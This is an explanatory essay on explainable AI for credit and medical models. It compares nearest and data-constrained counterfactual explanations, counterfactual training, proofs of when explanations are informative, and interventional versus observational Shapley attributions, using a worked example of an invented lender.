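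A defender of ECCCo could reply that the logits are part of the network, and that a network whose lowest-energy sevens look like noise has not learned what a seven is. That seems right as a warning about the network. It is a weaker reason to prefer ECCCo's counterfactual as an explanation of one decision, because another network could make exactly the same decisions with different energies.

The method also needs the classifier's gradients, so Altmeyer and colleagues did not apply it to decision trees. They think the penalties could work with searches that don't use gradients, but the measure of unfaithfulness could not.

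### Other meanings of "faithful"

Later papers use "faithful" differently. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), which proposes a method for image classifiers, calls explanations unfaithful when they do not match the model's exact decision logic. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* requires that the counterfactual lie on the data manifold, that realistic images close to it receive the same label, and that the change point straight across the decision boundary.

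The first of these conditions builds the manifold constraint into the definition of faithfulness, so an unrealistic counterfactual counts as unfaithful however accurately it describes what the classifier does. The conditions can also conflict. For the invented lender, the straight route across the boundary leaves the line debt = income immediately and never returns, so no counterfactual is both on the line and in the right direction. Bender and colleagues likewise include plausibility in what they call fidelity. Two papers can therefore both report more faithful explanations while measuring nearly opposite things, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing their results.

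### Changing the model instead

If an ordinary network gives unrealistic counterfactuals because it has learned the wrong things, a developer could train it to learn better ones. *Counterfactual Training*, which Altmeyer and three colleagues at Delft University of Technology released in January 2026, does this by generating counterfactuals while the model is still learning. The developer minimises a loss with four parts:

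classification loss + λ_div [E_θ(x⁺ | y⁺) − E_θ(x′ | y⁺)] + λ_adv (adversarial loss) + λ_reg (energy penalty)

The classification loss is the usual one. In the second part, x⁺ is a real example of the target class and x′ is a counterfactual for the same class. Minimizing this part lowers the real example's energy and raises the counterfactual's, so the model learns to treat the real example as more plausible. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel out. The adversarial loss trains the model to keep predicting the correct label for slightly altered inputs. The last part stops the energies from growing very large.

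Each round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a set of training cases. Give each one a random target class that differs from the model's current prediction, and pick a real example of that class.
2. Search for a counterfactual by gradient descent, for a limited number of steps. If the probability of the target class passes a threshold, keep the result as x′.
3. From the same search, keep the last version in which no feature has yet changed by more than a small amount. This serves as an adversarial example, at almost no extra cost.
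4. Update the model's parameters to reduce the loss, using the ordinary training data together with these extra examples.

The method can also account for features that people cannot change, such as age. For such a feature, the developer sets the value in the real example equal to the value in the counterfactual, so comparing the two does not push the model to change how it uses that feature. The comparison still affects how the model uses the other features, and the model should come to rely on them relatively more. The paper proves this for linear classifiers when each class follows a bell curve of the same shape and the features are uncorrelated within a class. Income and debt, for example, would usually be correlated.

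### How much the training helps

The researchers compared networks trained this way with ordinary networks of the same design on nine datasets, four of them artificial. They generated the counterfactuals with ECCCo, without its conformal term, both in training and in the final tests. The table shows one artificial dataset and the five real ones. The second column compares the counterfactuals' average distance to real examples, as before, and the third compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real examples as a group. A minus sign means the figure rose.

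| Dataset | Fall in average distance | Fall in group difference | Fall in cost with protected features | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary and new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 59% | 94% | 43% | 51%, 100% |
| Californian housing | 11% | 63% | 44% | 100%, 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% | 100%, 94% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | −18% | 100%, 72% |
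| Census incomes | 0% | 34% | 4% | 99%, 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% | −35% | 100%, 100% |

The paper's headline is that implausibility falls by up to 90 per cent. That figure comes from the concentric circles and from the more favourable of the two measures. On the credit and housing data, the average distance fell by about 10 per cent, which is still a real improvement. (The rise of 70 per cent for the digits means little, because its standard error is over 200 points.)

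The other headline result is that counterfactuals require 19 per cent less total change in the features, on average, when some features are protected. The results again vary widely between datasets. The total change fell by two thirds on Give Me Some Credit but rose on the credit card data and the digits. Over the five real datasets alone, the average fall is about 12 per cent. With no features protected, the total change rose slightly on average across all nine datasets.

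Both sets of figures cover only valid counterfactuals, and on two of the datasets the new training made these much harder to find. For the census data, the share of searches that succeeded fell from 99 to 68 per cent. The failed searches may well have been the difficult cases, and leaving them out would make the results look better than they are. The researchers point out that a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals, and that a valid counterfactual is of little use to someone if it requires extremely large changes.

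Protecting a feature did not always make the model less sensitive to it, as measured by a feature attribution method called integrated gradients. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. On Give Me Some Credit it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, even though costs fell most on this dataset. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that the data break the proof's assumptions or that the attribution used an unsuitable baseline. A lender who used counterfactual training to make a model rely less on age would need to check that it had worked.

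The clearest benefit was resistance to adversarial examples. On some datasets, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped almost to zero under attack, while the accuracy of networks given counterfactual training held up well. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network scored higher there by relying on meaningless associations. That is possible, but those associations helped it predict the test cases, and a lender might want to keep them.

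The experiments also provide some indirect support for ECCCo. When the researchers used REVISE to generate the counterfactuals during training, the improvements were usually smaller and plausibility sometimes got worse. We would expect this if REVISE's realism comes from its autoencoder, because a counterfactual that already looks realistic gives the model little to correct. The evidence is weaker because ECCCo also produced the counterfactuals in the final test, which may favour models trained with it.

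The paper acknowledges other limits. Protecting age does not address features that stand in for age. A developer could misuse the method by steering a model towards features that some groups find harder to change, such as education. Training takes longer because every round includes a search for counterfactuals. The method applies only to classification, and the paper's version needs a model with gradients.

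### Auditing a model already in use

Counterfactual training may reduce the conflict over the constraint for a lender that is still building its model. If the model's own counterfactuals are realistic, there is less reason to filter them, and a filter would hide less of the model's behavior.

Counterfactual training cannot help someone who is auditing a model that has already made decisions. Suppose a regulator wants to know why a lender refused certain applicants last year. Counterfactual training would change the model's parameters, so the resulting counterfactuals would describe the new model and not the one that refused those applicants. The same is true of the lighter version in the paper, which applies the method only in the second half of training and could be used to fine-tune an existing model. If the old model approved people with absurd profiles, the new training might well remove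 that fault. Future applicants would benefit, but the regulator would not find the fault by examining the new model, and the people the fault had affected would still need an explanation.

ECCCo doesn't change the model, so an auditor could use it on the original. The auditor would need access to the logits and gradients, which a lender may not provide. If the model is an ordinary network, the energy term would also make the search depend partly on a quantity that played no part in the decision about any applicant.

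## What a nearest counterfactual proves about a model

Under ECCCo's definition of faithfulness, two models that make identical predictions can have different faithful counterfactuals. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) instead judges an explanation by predictions alone, asking what someone who already knows the model's decision on one case can deduce from the explanation about the model's decisions on other cases. For counterfactuals, this depends largely on whether the search found the closest counterfactual.

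### When an explanation is informative

Suppose an applicant knows only that a lender's model f belongs to some class of functions F, such as all decision trees. The lender refuses the application x₀. The applicant can now discard every function that would have given a different output at x₀, which leaves

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

An explanation narrows this set to F_explain, the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct.

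Now draw a random sample S of n cases from the population, and write F_predict|S for all the patterns of outputs that functions in F_predict can produce on those cases. The explanation is informative for samples of size n if

Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern of outputs that the decision alone allows.

An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its boxes, so its gradient at an applicant's position is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero excludes trees that split exactly at one of the applicant's values. But shifting each such split slightly gives a tree that is still allowed and has the same outputs on the sample, so the gradient excludes no behaviour on the sample. An explanation that only repeats the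 lender's decision is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement. An explanation can meet it and still be of little use, because the definition does not measure how much the applicant learns or whether a person could work it out.

### Strong and weak counterfactuals

They call a counterfactual strong if it is provably the closest input with a different decision, and weak if it is any input with a different decision, however far away. Their theorem assumes that the population has a positive density everywhere, so every region with nonzero volume contains some share of the population.

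Strong counterfactuals are informative even for classes as flexible as trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions. If the counterfactual lies at distance r from the applicant, the model must refuse everyone closer than r, because any closer profile it approved would have been the counterfactual instead. A random sample has some chance of falling entirely within that distance. Before the explanation, the applicant could not rule out that the model approved those cases, but now knows that it refuses them.

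Weak counterfactuals are uninformative for the same classes. These classes are so flexible that some function in them fits any finite set of points. Take any pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible after the refusal. The counterfactual adds one requirement, at one point, and the chance that the sample includes exactly that point is zero. Some function therefore meets the requirement and still produces the pattern. Collecting more weak counterfactuals does not help, since a thousand of them fix the decision at only a thousand points. (This is a standard of certainty. An auditor might still draw probable conclusions from a thousand points, a possibility that Günther and colleagues leave to future work.)

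A weak counterfactual becomes informative if the applicant knows that the model is simple enough. The theorem covers two cases.

- **The model is a tree of limited depth.** A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. Picture seven groups of people in a row leading away from the applicant, with decisions that alternate between approval and refusal. The tree needs all eight leaves to fit these groups and the applicant. A counterfactual on the applicant's other side would need a ninth, so it rules this pattern out.
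- **The score can change only so fast, and the lender reports the counterfactual's score.** If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance and the counterfactual scores s, every input closer to it than |s|/L receives the same decision.

The invented lender's score, 2 × income − debt, changes by at most 2.24 per unit of distance. An applicant who knew this could be sure of approval anywhere within 0.22 of a counterfactual with a score of 0.5. The nearest counterfactual has a score of 0 and offers no such margin. It proves that no combination of changes smaller than 0.45 would have been enough. This is useful to know, but it concerns refusals around the applicant's current position, not approvals around the target. An applicant who follows the advice and ends up slightly off target could still be refused. Black and colleagues' Stable Neighbor Search looks for counterfactuals with a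 wide margin, where the score is high and changes slowly.

Two searches can also return the same counterfactual and prove different things. Many practical methods change one feature at a time and report the smallest change that reverses the decision. For the invented applicant, that is an income 0.5 higher with debt unchanged, which is also the nearest counterfactual by Manhattan distance. A full search by Manhattan distance proves that the lender refuses every profile whose changes add up to less than 0.5. The one-feature search proves this only for profiles that match the applicant exactly on either income or debt. With continuous features, the chance of drawing such a profile is zero, which is why Günther and colleagues find these counterfactuals uninformative for complex models.

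### What the constraint does to the proof

They add that every relaxed version of the strong definition they worked with was uninformative for complex models. Constrained counterfactuals still seem to be informative, even though they are usually not the closest. This is an inference from the theorem's proof, since the theorem itself does not cover them. The one-feature search fails because the set it searches contains practically nobody, a problem that a region holding practically all the data does not have.

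If an exact search finds the constrained counterfactual, the model must reject every point on the data manifold M that is closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. This is informative if some of the population lies among those closer points. It proves nothing about inputs off M, and the model could approve all of them, including profiles almost identical to the applicant's.

The constrained counterfactual is at least as far away as the nearest one, so its proof covers at least as much of M. Suppose everyone in the lender's population lies exactly on the line debt = income, and the applicant is at (−1, −1) as before.

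| | Nearest counterfactual | Constrained counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from applicant | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Incomes on the line that the lender provably refuses | −1.32 to −0.68 | −2 to 0 |
| Share of the population with those incomes | 15% | 48% |
| Profiles off the line that the lender provably refuses | all within 0.45 | none |

This is a better argument for the constraint than most its defenders have offered. An exact constrained counterfactual can prove more than the nearest counterfactual about how the model treats real people, though it proves less about how the model treats unusual ones.

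The proof also helps explain why the constrained counterfactual could not expose the lender that rewards debt and penalises income. That lender has the same constrained counterfactual as the original one, and therefore the same proven refusals. The two lenders' nearest counterfactuals also prove the same refusals, because they are equally far from the applicant, but they lie in different places. An applicant who knows that the rule is linear can work out the whole decision boundary from the nearest counterfactual, because the boundary must pass through that point at right angles to the line joining it to the applicant. The constrained counterfactual shows only that the boundary passes through the average person's profile.

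Even without any such knowledge, the second lender's nearest counterfactual proves that the model approves a profile with less income and more debt than an applicant it refused. This counts for nothing under the theorem because a single point has zero probability. But an auditor might consider it the most important fact about the model, and it holds whether or not the search found the minimum.

The proof from a constrained counterfactual can also turn out to be empty, depending on how the designer draws M.

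One such case occurs when the model approves everyone in the dense region. Artelt and Hammer showed that the programmer can then drop the classifier from the computation. The region contains no points closer than the counterfactual for the model to reject, so even an exact search yields only a weak counterfactual.

A search through an autoencoder covers only the decoder's outputs, which form a thin surface within the space of all records. Real cases usually lie near that surface but not exactly on it, so the surface has zero probability, like the set that the one-feature search explores. Extending the proof to real cases requires assuming that the model's decision does not change in the small gap between them and the surface. Methods that return only members of a dataset need a similar assumption, because they check a finite number of points.

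Restricting a proof to realistic inputs has the same effect on other kinds of explanation. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) studies explanations that list a minimal set of features sufficient to guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. In one example, a model predicts that a man earns at least $50,000, and his education, marital status, occupation and relationship (recorded as "husband") guarantee that prediction. Every husband in the data is married, so marital status can be left out if the guarantee only has to hold for people who fit that rule. The explanation becomes shorter but covers fewer inputs. Yu and colleagues also report which rules each explanation relied on, so a reader can reject a doubtful rule. A lender could do the same by stating which profiles its search excluded.

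### An attribution that reveals nothing about the data

The manifold matters even more in Günther and colleagues' result on interventional Shapley values, a feature attribution method. This method fills in missing features independently of the known ones, so it may query the model on combinations that never occur.

Suppose a square is divided into a grid of cells, and the model's output is constant within each cell and lies between −1 and 1. If the data are spread over the whole square, the Shapley values are informative. They add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction, so they reveal the average and rule out any pattern of outputs with a different one. A large enough sample can include a case from every cell, which determines the whole function.

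Now suppose that all the data lie on the diagonal and that the average output is known to be zero. The Shapley values become completely uninformative. For a case on the diagonal, they depend on the other cells in its row and column, none of which contains any data. Whatever the model does elsewhere on the diagonal, some choice of outputs for those empty cells produces the same attribution. (The average has to be known in advance because the Shapley values would otherwise reveal it.)

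A small version with income and debt shows what the attribution does depend on. Let each be either low or high, and let half the population have both low and half have both high. The model gives −1 to the first half and 1 to the second. Call its output a for someone with low income and high debt, and b for someone with high income and low debt. Neither kind of person exists. For an applicant with low income and low debt, the Shapley values are

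income: −1/2 + (a − b)/4
debt: −1/2 − (a − b)/4

If the lender rewards income and penalises debt, so that a = −1 and b = 1, income receives −1 and debt receives 0. If the lender does the reverse, income receives 0 and debt receives −1. Every real applicant gets the same treatment from both lenders. The attribution distinguishes the two lenders, which an auditor may want, but it is not evidence of how the lender treats other real applicants.

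A nearest counterfactual avoids this problem, even when it is a profile that nobody has. The model refuses every profile closer to the real applicant than the counterfactual, and these will normally include other real applicants. An explanation can therefore rely on the model's output off the manifold and still show something about the model's decisions on real cases.

### Whether anyone finds the minimum

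All of this may seem irrelevant in practice if nobody can find the closest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues themselves write that practical counterfactuals come from search heuristics and are never strong. If so, the nearest and constrained counterfactuals that people receive are both weak, and neither proves anything about a complex model beyond a single point.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, note that existing methods usually find a valid counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the best. They also review proofs that finding the nearest one is computationally hard for ensembles and most single models, and add proofs that in some settings even getting close to it is hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that the problem is easy for a perceptron,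 which has one linear boundary, but NP-complete for networks with several layers.

These results describe the worst case, but the typical case is manageable for some widely used models. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, found provably optimal counterfactuals for forests within seconds. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) made the search faster in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*. A forest compares each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so two values between the same neighbouring thresholds lead to the same decision. The search therefore only has to choose an interval for each numerical feature, and a solver can discard whole groups of combinations once it has proved that they contain nothing better than the best counterfactual found so far.

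They tested forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. They also ran the search with a plausibility constraint based on an isolation forest, an outlier detector that they set to reject the most unusual 10 per cent of the training data. The table gives their results for six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Nearest counterfactuals that were already plausible | Median time, nearest | Median time, constrained |
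|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 96% | 4.6 s | 10.9 s |
| Reoffending | 82% | 2.0 s | 17.8 s |
| Credit card defaults | 70% | 3.1 s | 12.9 s |
| German credit | 68% | 3.4 s | 12.2 s |
| Spam email | 50% | 11.6 s | 43.4 s |
| Wheat seeds | 18% | 1.6 s | 18.5 s |

So a lender that uses a forest of this size can produce either kind of counterfactual and prove that it is the closest of its kind. The constrained one is also likely to be informative, because the isolation forest's region holds about nine-tenths of the data. On the two credit datasets, about 70 per cent of the nearest counterfactuals were already plausible by this fairly lenient standard. In those cases the two counterfactuals are the same point, so the applicant gets both proofs.

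*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) reduces the time to milliseconds by doing most of the computation in advance. The method converts the forest into an equivalent set of boxes, each with a single decision, and stores them in a searchable index. For each applicant, the program searches for the closest box with the desired decision. It skips a group of boxes only when the group's outer limits are further away than the closest box found so far, so it never misses a closer one.

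Neural networks are harder, but exact methods exist for some of them. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) reports distance guarantees for networks trained on census, reoffending and credit data, with run times comparable to gradient-based searches. *CONFEX* (2025) describes an exact search for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. Exact methods would probably be impractical for a large image classifier, so the objection is much stronger for images than for loans.

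A heuristic can return a counterfactual that is much farther away than the nearest one. Khouna and colleagues cite comparisons in which heuristics recommended changes more than ten times as large as necessary. An applicant who assumed that such a counterfactual was the nearest would wrongly conclude that no smaller change could work.

A search can prove something about a model even if it stops early. The solver that Khouna and colleagues use keeps a lower bound on the distance to the closest counterfactual and raises it during the search. If the solver stops after finding a counterfactual at a distance of 0.6 and proving that none lies within 0.4, then the model refuses everyone within 0.4 of the applicant. By the reasoning behind the theorem, this result is already informative, as long as the lender reports the bound with the counterfactual.

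## Loans and leukaemia: true to the model or true to the data

To score each feature's contribution to a prediction, a feature attribution program has to estimate what the model would have predicted without some of the features. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the program fills the gap with a value from elsewhere. Researchers who work on feature attribution have had their own dispute about whether the resulting profile has to be realistic.

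### Dividing a score among its features

The most widely used attributions go back to 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Write v(S) for what a group S can earn on its own. The members join one at a time, and each newcomer receives the difference that their arrival makes. Since that difference can depend on who is already there, Shapley averaged over every possible order:

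φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the group that had joined before member i. This rule is attractive because it is the only one that divides up exactly the total, treats interchangeable members alike, gives nothing to a member who never makes a difference, and stays consistent when two ventures merge. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out this theorem in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

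In an attribution, the features are the members and v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are known. The theorem does not say how to calculate that average. There are two main candidates:

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here f is the model's score, x is the applicant and X is a random member of the population. The observational version averages the score over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. The interventional version averages the score over everybody, after replacing each person's values for those features with the applicant's and leaving their other features unchanged. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to mark a value that someone has set instead of observed. Many papers call the two versions conditional and marginal, respectively. They are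 equal when the features are independent.

### Two attributions for the invented applicant

The invented lender uses two features, income and debt, which have a correlation of 0.99. The lender's score, 2 × income − debt, averages 0 across the population, and the applicant, whose income and debt are both −1, scores −1. The attribution has to divide that shortfall of 1 between income and debt.

Suppose the program is given only the applicant's income, which is −1. The interventional version leaves debt at its population average of 0, so the average score is −2. The observational version averages over people with an income of −1. Their average debt is −0.99, so their average score is −2 + 0.99 = −1.01. The same reasoning gives the values for debt.

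| Known features | Interventional average score | Observational average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | −2 | −1.01 |
| Debt only | 1 | −0.98 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Two features can join in only two orders. In the interventional column, income changes the score from 0 to −2 if it joins first and from 1 to −1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −2. Debt adds 1 in either order. In the observational column, income contributes −1.01 if it joins first and −0.02 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.515. Debt contributes −0.98 if it joins first and +0.01 if it joins second, which average to −0.485.

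Both pairs add up to −1, but they give the applicant very different explanations. According to the interventional values, low income lowered the score by 2 points and low debt raised it by 1, as in the lender's formula. The observational value for low debt is negative and almost as large as the one for low income, even though the model adds points for low debt. This is because low debt is a sign of low income, so someone who knew only the applicant's debt would expect a low score. For this applicant, debt's observational value is negative whenever the correlation between income and debt is above two-thirds.

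The drawback of the interventional values is that calculating them means scoring very unlikely profiles, such as an income of −1 with a debt of 0. This profile is at a Mahalanobis distance of 7.1 from the population mean, and only about one person in 80 billion is that far away. The nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 4.3.

### When a feature the model ignores gets credit

In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, Lundberg and Lee defined the observational version. Because that was hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional version by assuming that features were independent. Kjersti Aas and colleagues then worked on estimating the observational version properly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that such improvements were a mistake,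 because the interventional version was the right definition.

Their argument distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. Income may affect a person's debt, or age may affect both, but the algorithm receives income and debt as separate entries, and either can be changed without changing the other. The output depends only on the entries, so to measure the effect of one, we should set it and draw the others from their usual distribution. This is the interventional formula, and it doesn't require knowing how income and debt influence each other in the world.

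Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, which is ½ above the average. The interventional version attributes all of that ½ to the first feature, while the observational version attributes ¼ to each.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the principle that this breaks, which they call the Dummy axiom. A feature i is a dummy if, for any two values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and every setting of the other features,

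f(xᵢ; others) = f(xᵢ′; others)

An attribution satisfies the axiom if it gives every dummy a value of zero. Shapley's theorem alone does not guarantee this, because its condition about members who make no difference applies to v, not f. Under the observational version, a feature the model ignores can still change v, because learning its value tells us something about the features the model does use.

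They found the same failure in a linear model trained on real data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the observational version gave non-zero values to the other seven. The observational version can also get the direction of a feature's effect wrong, as an example in their appendix shows. There, the model's score is 100x + y, and the three combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. When x = 1, the observational value of y is about +16 if y is 0 and −8 if y is 1, even though a higher y always raises the score.

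Some of their other complaints concern estimation. If no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, knowing one feature identifies the patient, so the first feature added receives the entire attribution. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same value. Grouping similar patients avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar patients must be to share a group. A better estimator might solve that problem, but no estimator can make the observational version satisfy the Dummy axiom when features are correlated.

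The numerical tests in the Janzing paper add little to its argument. They compare both versions with the "true" attribution for linear models, which the paper takes to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional version had smaller errors, but for a linear model it equals that formula, so its only errors came from sampling.

The word "interventional" can also mislead, because the intervention changes the lender's file, not the applicant's life. This suits the mistyped income in the first section, but not the applicant whose mortgage grows after a raise. If debt rises by 0.99 for each unit of income, raising this applicant's income to the average improves the score by 1.01. Neither income attribution, −2 or −0.515, matches this.

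### Loan applicants

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and the creators of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee, argued that neither version is right in general. They said the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the process that produced the data, and they tested one case of each.

They used linear models, for which the interventional value has a simple formula:

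φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean. For the applicant's income, the value is 2 × (−1 − 0) = −2, as before. The observational values are harder to calculate because they require the expected value of every missing feature given every possible set of known ones. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution and found a way to do the slow part once for the whole population, so that each person's attribution then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

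The first case was a bank deciding on loans. The model was a logistic regression trained to predict who would default, using data from LendingClub, a site where people lend to one another. It adds up weighted features to give the log odds of default. The features included the applicant's age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested.

They ranked each applicant's features twice, once by each version of the Shapley value. They then set the top feature to its population mean, then the next, for up to ten features, and recorded the predicted log odds after each change. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

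This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model setting feature i to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's interventional value. If the ranking runs from the largest contribution to risk downwards, no other order can lower the log odds more at any step. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment does show that the gap is large on real loan data, so the choice of version matters in practice.

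The observational ranking goes wrong for the invented applicant. It lists income first and debt second, both as factors that lower the score. Setting income to its mean raises the score from −1 to 1, but then setting debt to its mean lowers it to 0, because the applicant's below-average debt had been raising the score.

The guarantee depends on the model being linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose values add up to a prediction's difference from the average and that treat each feature separately when the model does. Interventional Shapley values meet both conditions. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using such an attribution to decide whether to raise or lower a feature may be no better than guessing.

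A model with one feature shows why. The attribution must equal the model's score minus the average score, because no other feature shares the difference. If a person scores 1 below average, the attribution is −1 whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the score. Observational values have the same problem in this example, although they fall outside the theorem when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly about the change in question, which is roughly what a counterfactual search does.

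### Leukaemia genes

The second case was medical research, where biologists often train a model to predict how patients' cells will respond to a drug, then decide what to test next by looking at which genes the model relies on. They have little interest in the model itself, since many other models might have predicted the response equally well.

Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes determined it. To do this, they picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, summed their activity and added noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model whose penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values across many samples.

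Both versions found the causal genes faster than a random ranking, which would find about four causal genes per hundred. The observational version found more than the interventional one at every point in the list. A Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the causal gene and keeps a correlated one, the interventional version gives the causal gene no credit, as the Dummy axiom requires. The observational version splits the credit between the two, so the causal gene still ranks highly.

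The same sharing of credit misled the loan applicant, because the lender's coefficient for debt determines who gets a loan. It helps the biologist because the companion gene's coefficient is an accident of training.

The researchers also found that they could spread the credit by changing the model. They used an Elastic Net, a linear model whose penalty, unlike a Lasso's, tends to keep correlated genes together. Using interventional values, they found more causal genes with the Elastic Net than with a Lasso, and did about as well as with observational values for a Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while estimating the observational values took six hours. *Counterfactual Training* likewise changes the model instead of the explanation.

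This case is limited evidence because the response was a simple sum, which suits a linear model well. Real drug responses may depend on combinations of genes. Sharing credit also gives credit to genes that are correlated with a causal gene but have no effect themselves. Including such genes is unacceptable in a list of causes, but acceptable in a list of candidates to test in the laboratory.

Chen and colleagues also used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it in the explanation, its observational attributions were not zero and the other features became relatively less important. Observational attributions can therefore change when an analyst adds a feature that the model does not use.

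### How closely the two debates match

The parallel with counterfactuals is easiest to see with the invented lender and its opposite, the one that rewards debt and penalises income.

| Explanation | 2 × income − debt | 2 × debt − income |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | (−0.6, −1.2) | (−1.2, −0.6) |
| Constrained counterfactual | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Interventional values (income, debt) | −2, +1 | +1, −2 |
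| Observational values (income, debt) | −0.515, −0.485 | −0.485, −0.515 |

The two explanations that query unrealistic profiles clearly distinguish the lenders, while the two that stay near the data distinguish them barely or not at all.

Nearest counterfactuals also satisfy something like the Dummy axiom. They never change a feature that the model ignores, because restoring its original value would shorten the distance without changing the decision. Constrained counterfactuals can break this rule. If the lender looked only at income, the constrained counterfactual on the line debt = income would still be (0, 0), which changes debt even though debt has no effect on the decision.

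Yet the two debates draw opposite conclusions from the loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Defenders of constrained counterfactuals treat this applicant as their main reason for staying near the data, while Chen and colleagues treat the same applicant as their main reason for ignoring it. Chen and colleagues can do so because of how they measured success. Their loan experiment is itself a counterfactual test, since it changed an applicant's features and checked the model's new output, but it did not check whether the applicant could make the change. One of the features was age, which no applicant can set to the population mean. The test also ignored how the features move together and used the model's own prediction to measure improvement. A ranking could therefore do well on the test and still give advice that no applicant could follow.

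So the experiment supports using interventional values to find out which inputs drove a decision, but it doesn't settle the dispute over recourse. Sundararajan and Najmi come closer to settling it with a third version, which fills in missing features from a single chosen profile called a baseline. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything that cannot change. Features such as age then get an attribution of zero, and the attribution covers only what the applicant might alter.

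If we use the constrained counterfactual (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions for the invented applicant are −2 for income and +1 for debt, the same as the interventional ones. For the opposite lender they are +1 and −2. The attributions differ even though both lenders have the same baseline, because the program also scores the mixed profiles (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are both far from the data.

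### Where the parallel fails

Unrealistic inputs are harder for an applicant to notice in an attribution than in a counterfactual, so the objection to them is stronger for attributions in this respect. A counterfactual is a single input, and an applicant who is told to hold a negative number of loans can see that something is wrong. An attribution averages over many inputs. With ten features there are 1,024 sets of known features, and the program fills in each incomplete set many times. The applicant receives only the resulting interventional values and cannot see the impossible profiles that went into them. Günther and colleagues' result also supports the stronger objection to attributions, since a nearest counterfactual is proof of something about real applicants nearby, while interventional values can be uninformative about them.

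Being on the manifold also means less for an attribution than for a counterfactual. A constrained counterfactual may be a poor guide to the model, but anyone can check that the model approves that profile. An observational value of −0.485 for debt does not correspond to anything the model does with debt, because it mixes the model's rule with correlations in the population. A reader who has only the number cannot separate the two.

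Interventional values also depend on the population, despite being "true to the model". If everyone else's debt fell until the average was −2, the same applicant's debt would contribute −1 instead of +1, even though the model had not changed. The nearest counterfactual would not change unless the lender rescaled its distance measure.

Attributions also don't depend on the threshold. The lender approves scores of 0 or more, but the applicant's Shapley values would be the same if the threshold were 3. These values explain why the score is below average, but a counterfactual is needed to show what would have changed the decision.

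Counterfactuals and attributions share one limitation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution can both point people towards a better decision and change smoothly from one person to the next. It treats counterfactual explanations as one of its cases. For example, a lender might approve small and large loans but refuse those in between. Someone just below the middle of the refused range should ask for less, and someone just above it should ask for more, so the advice must either jump at the middle or shrink to nothing there.

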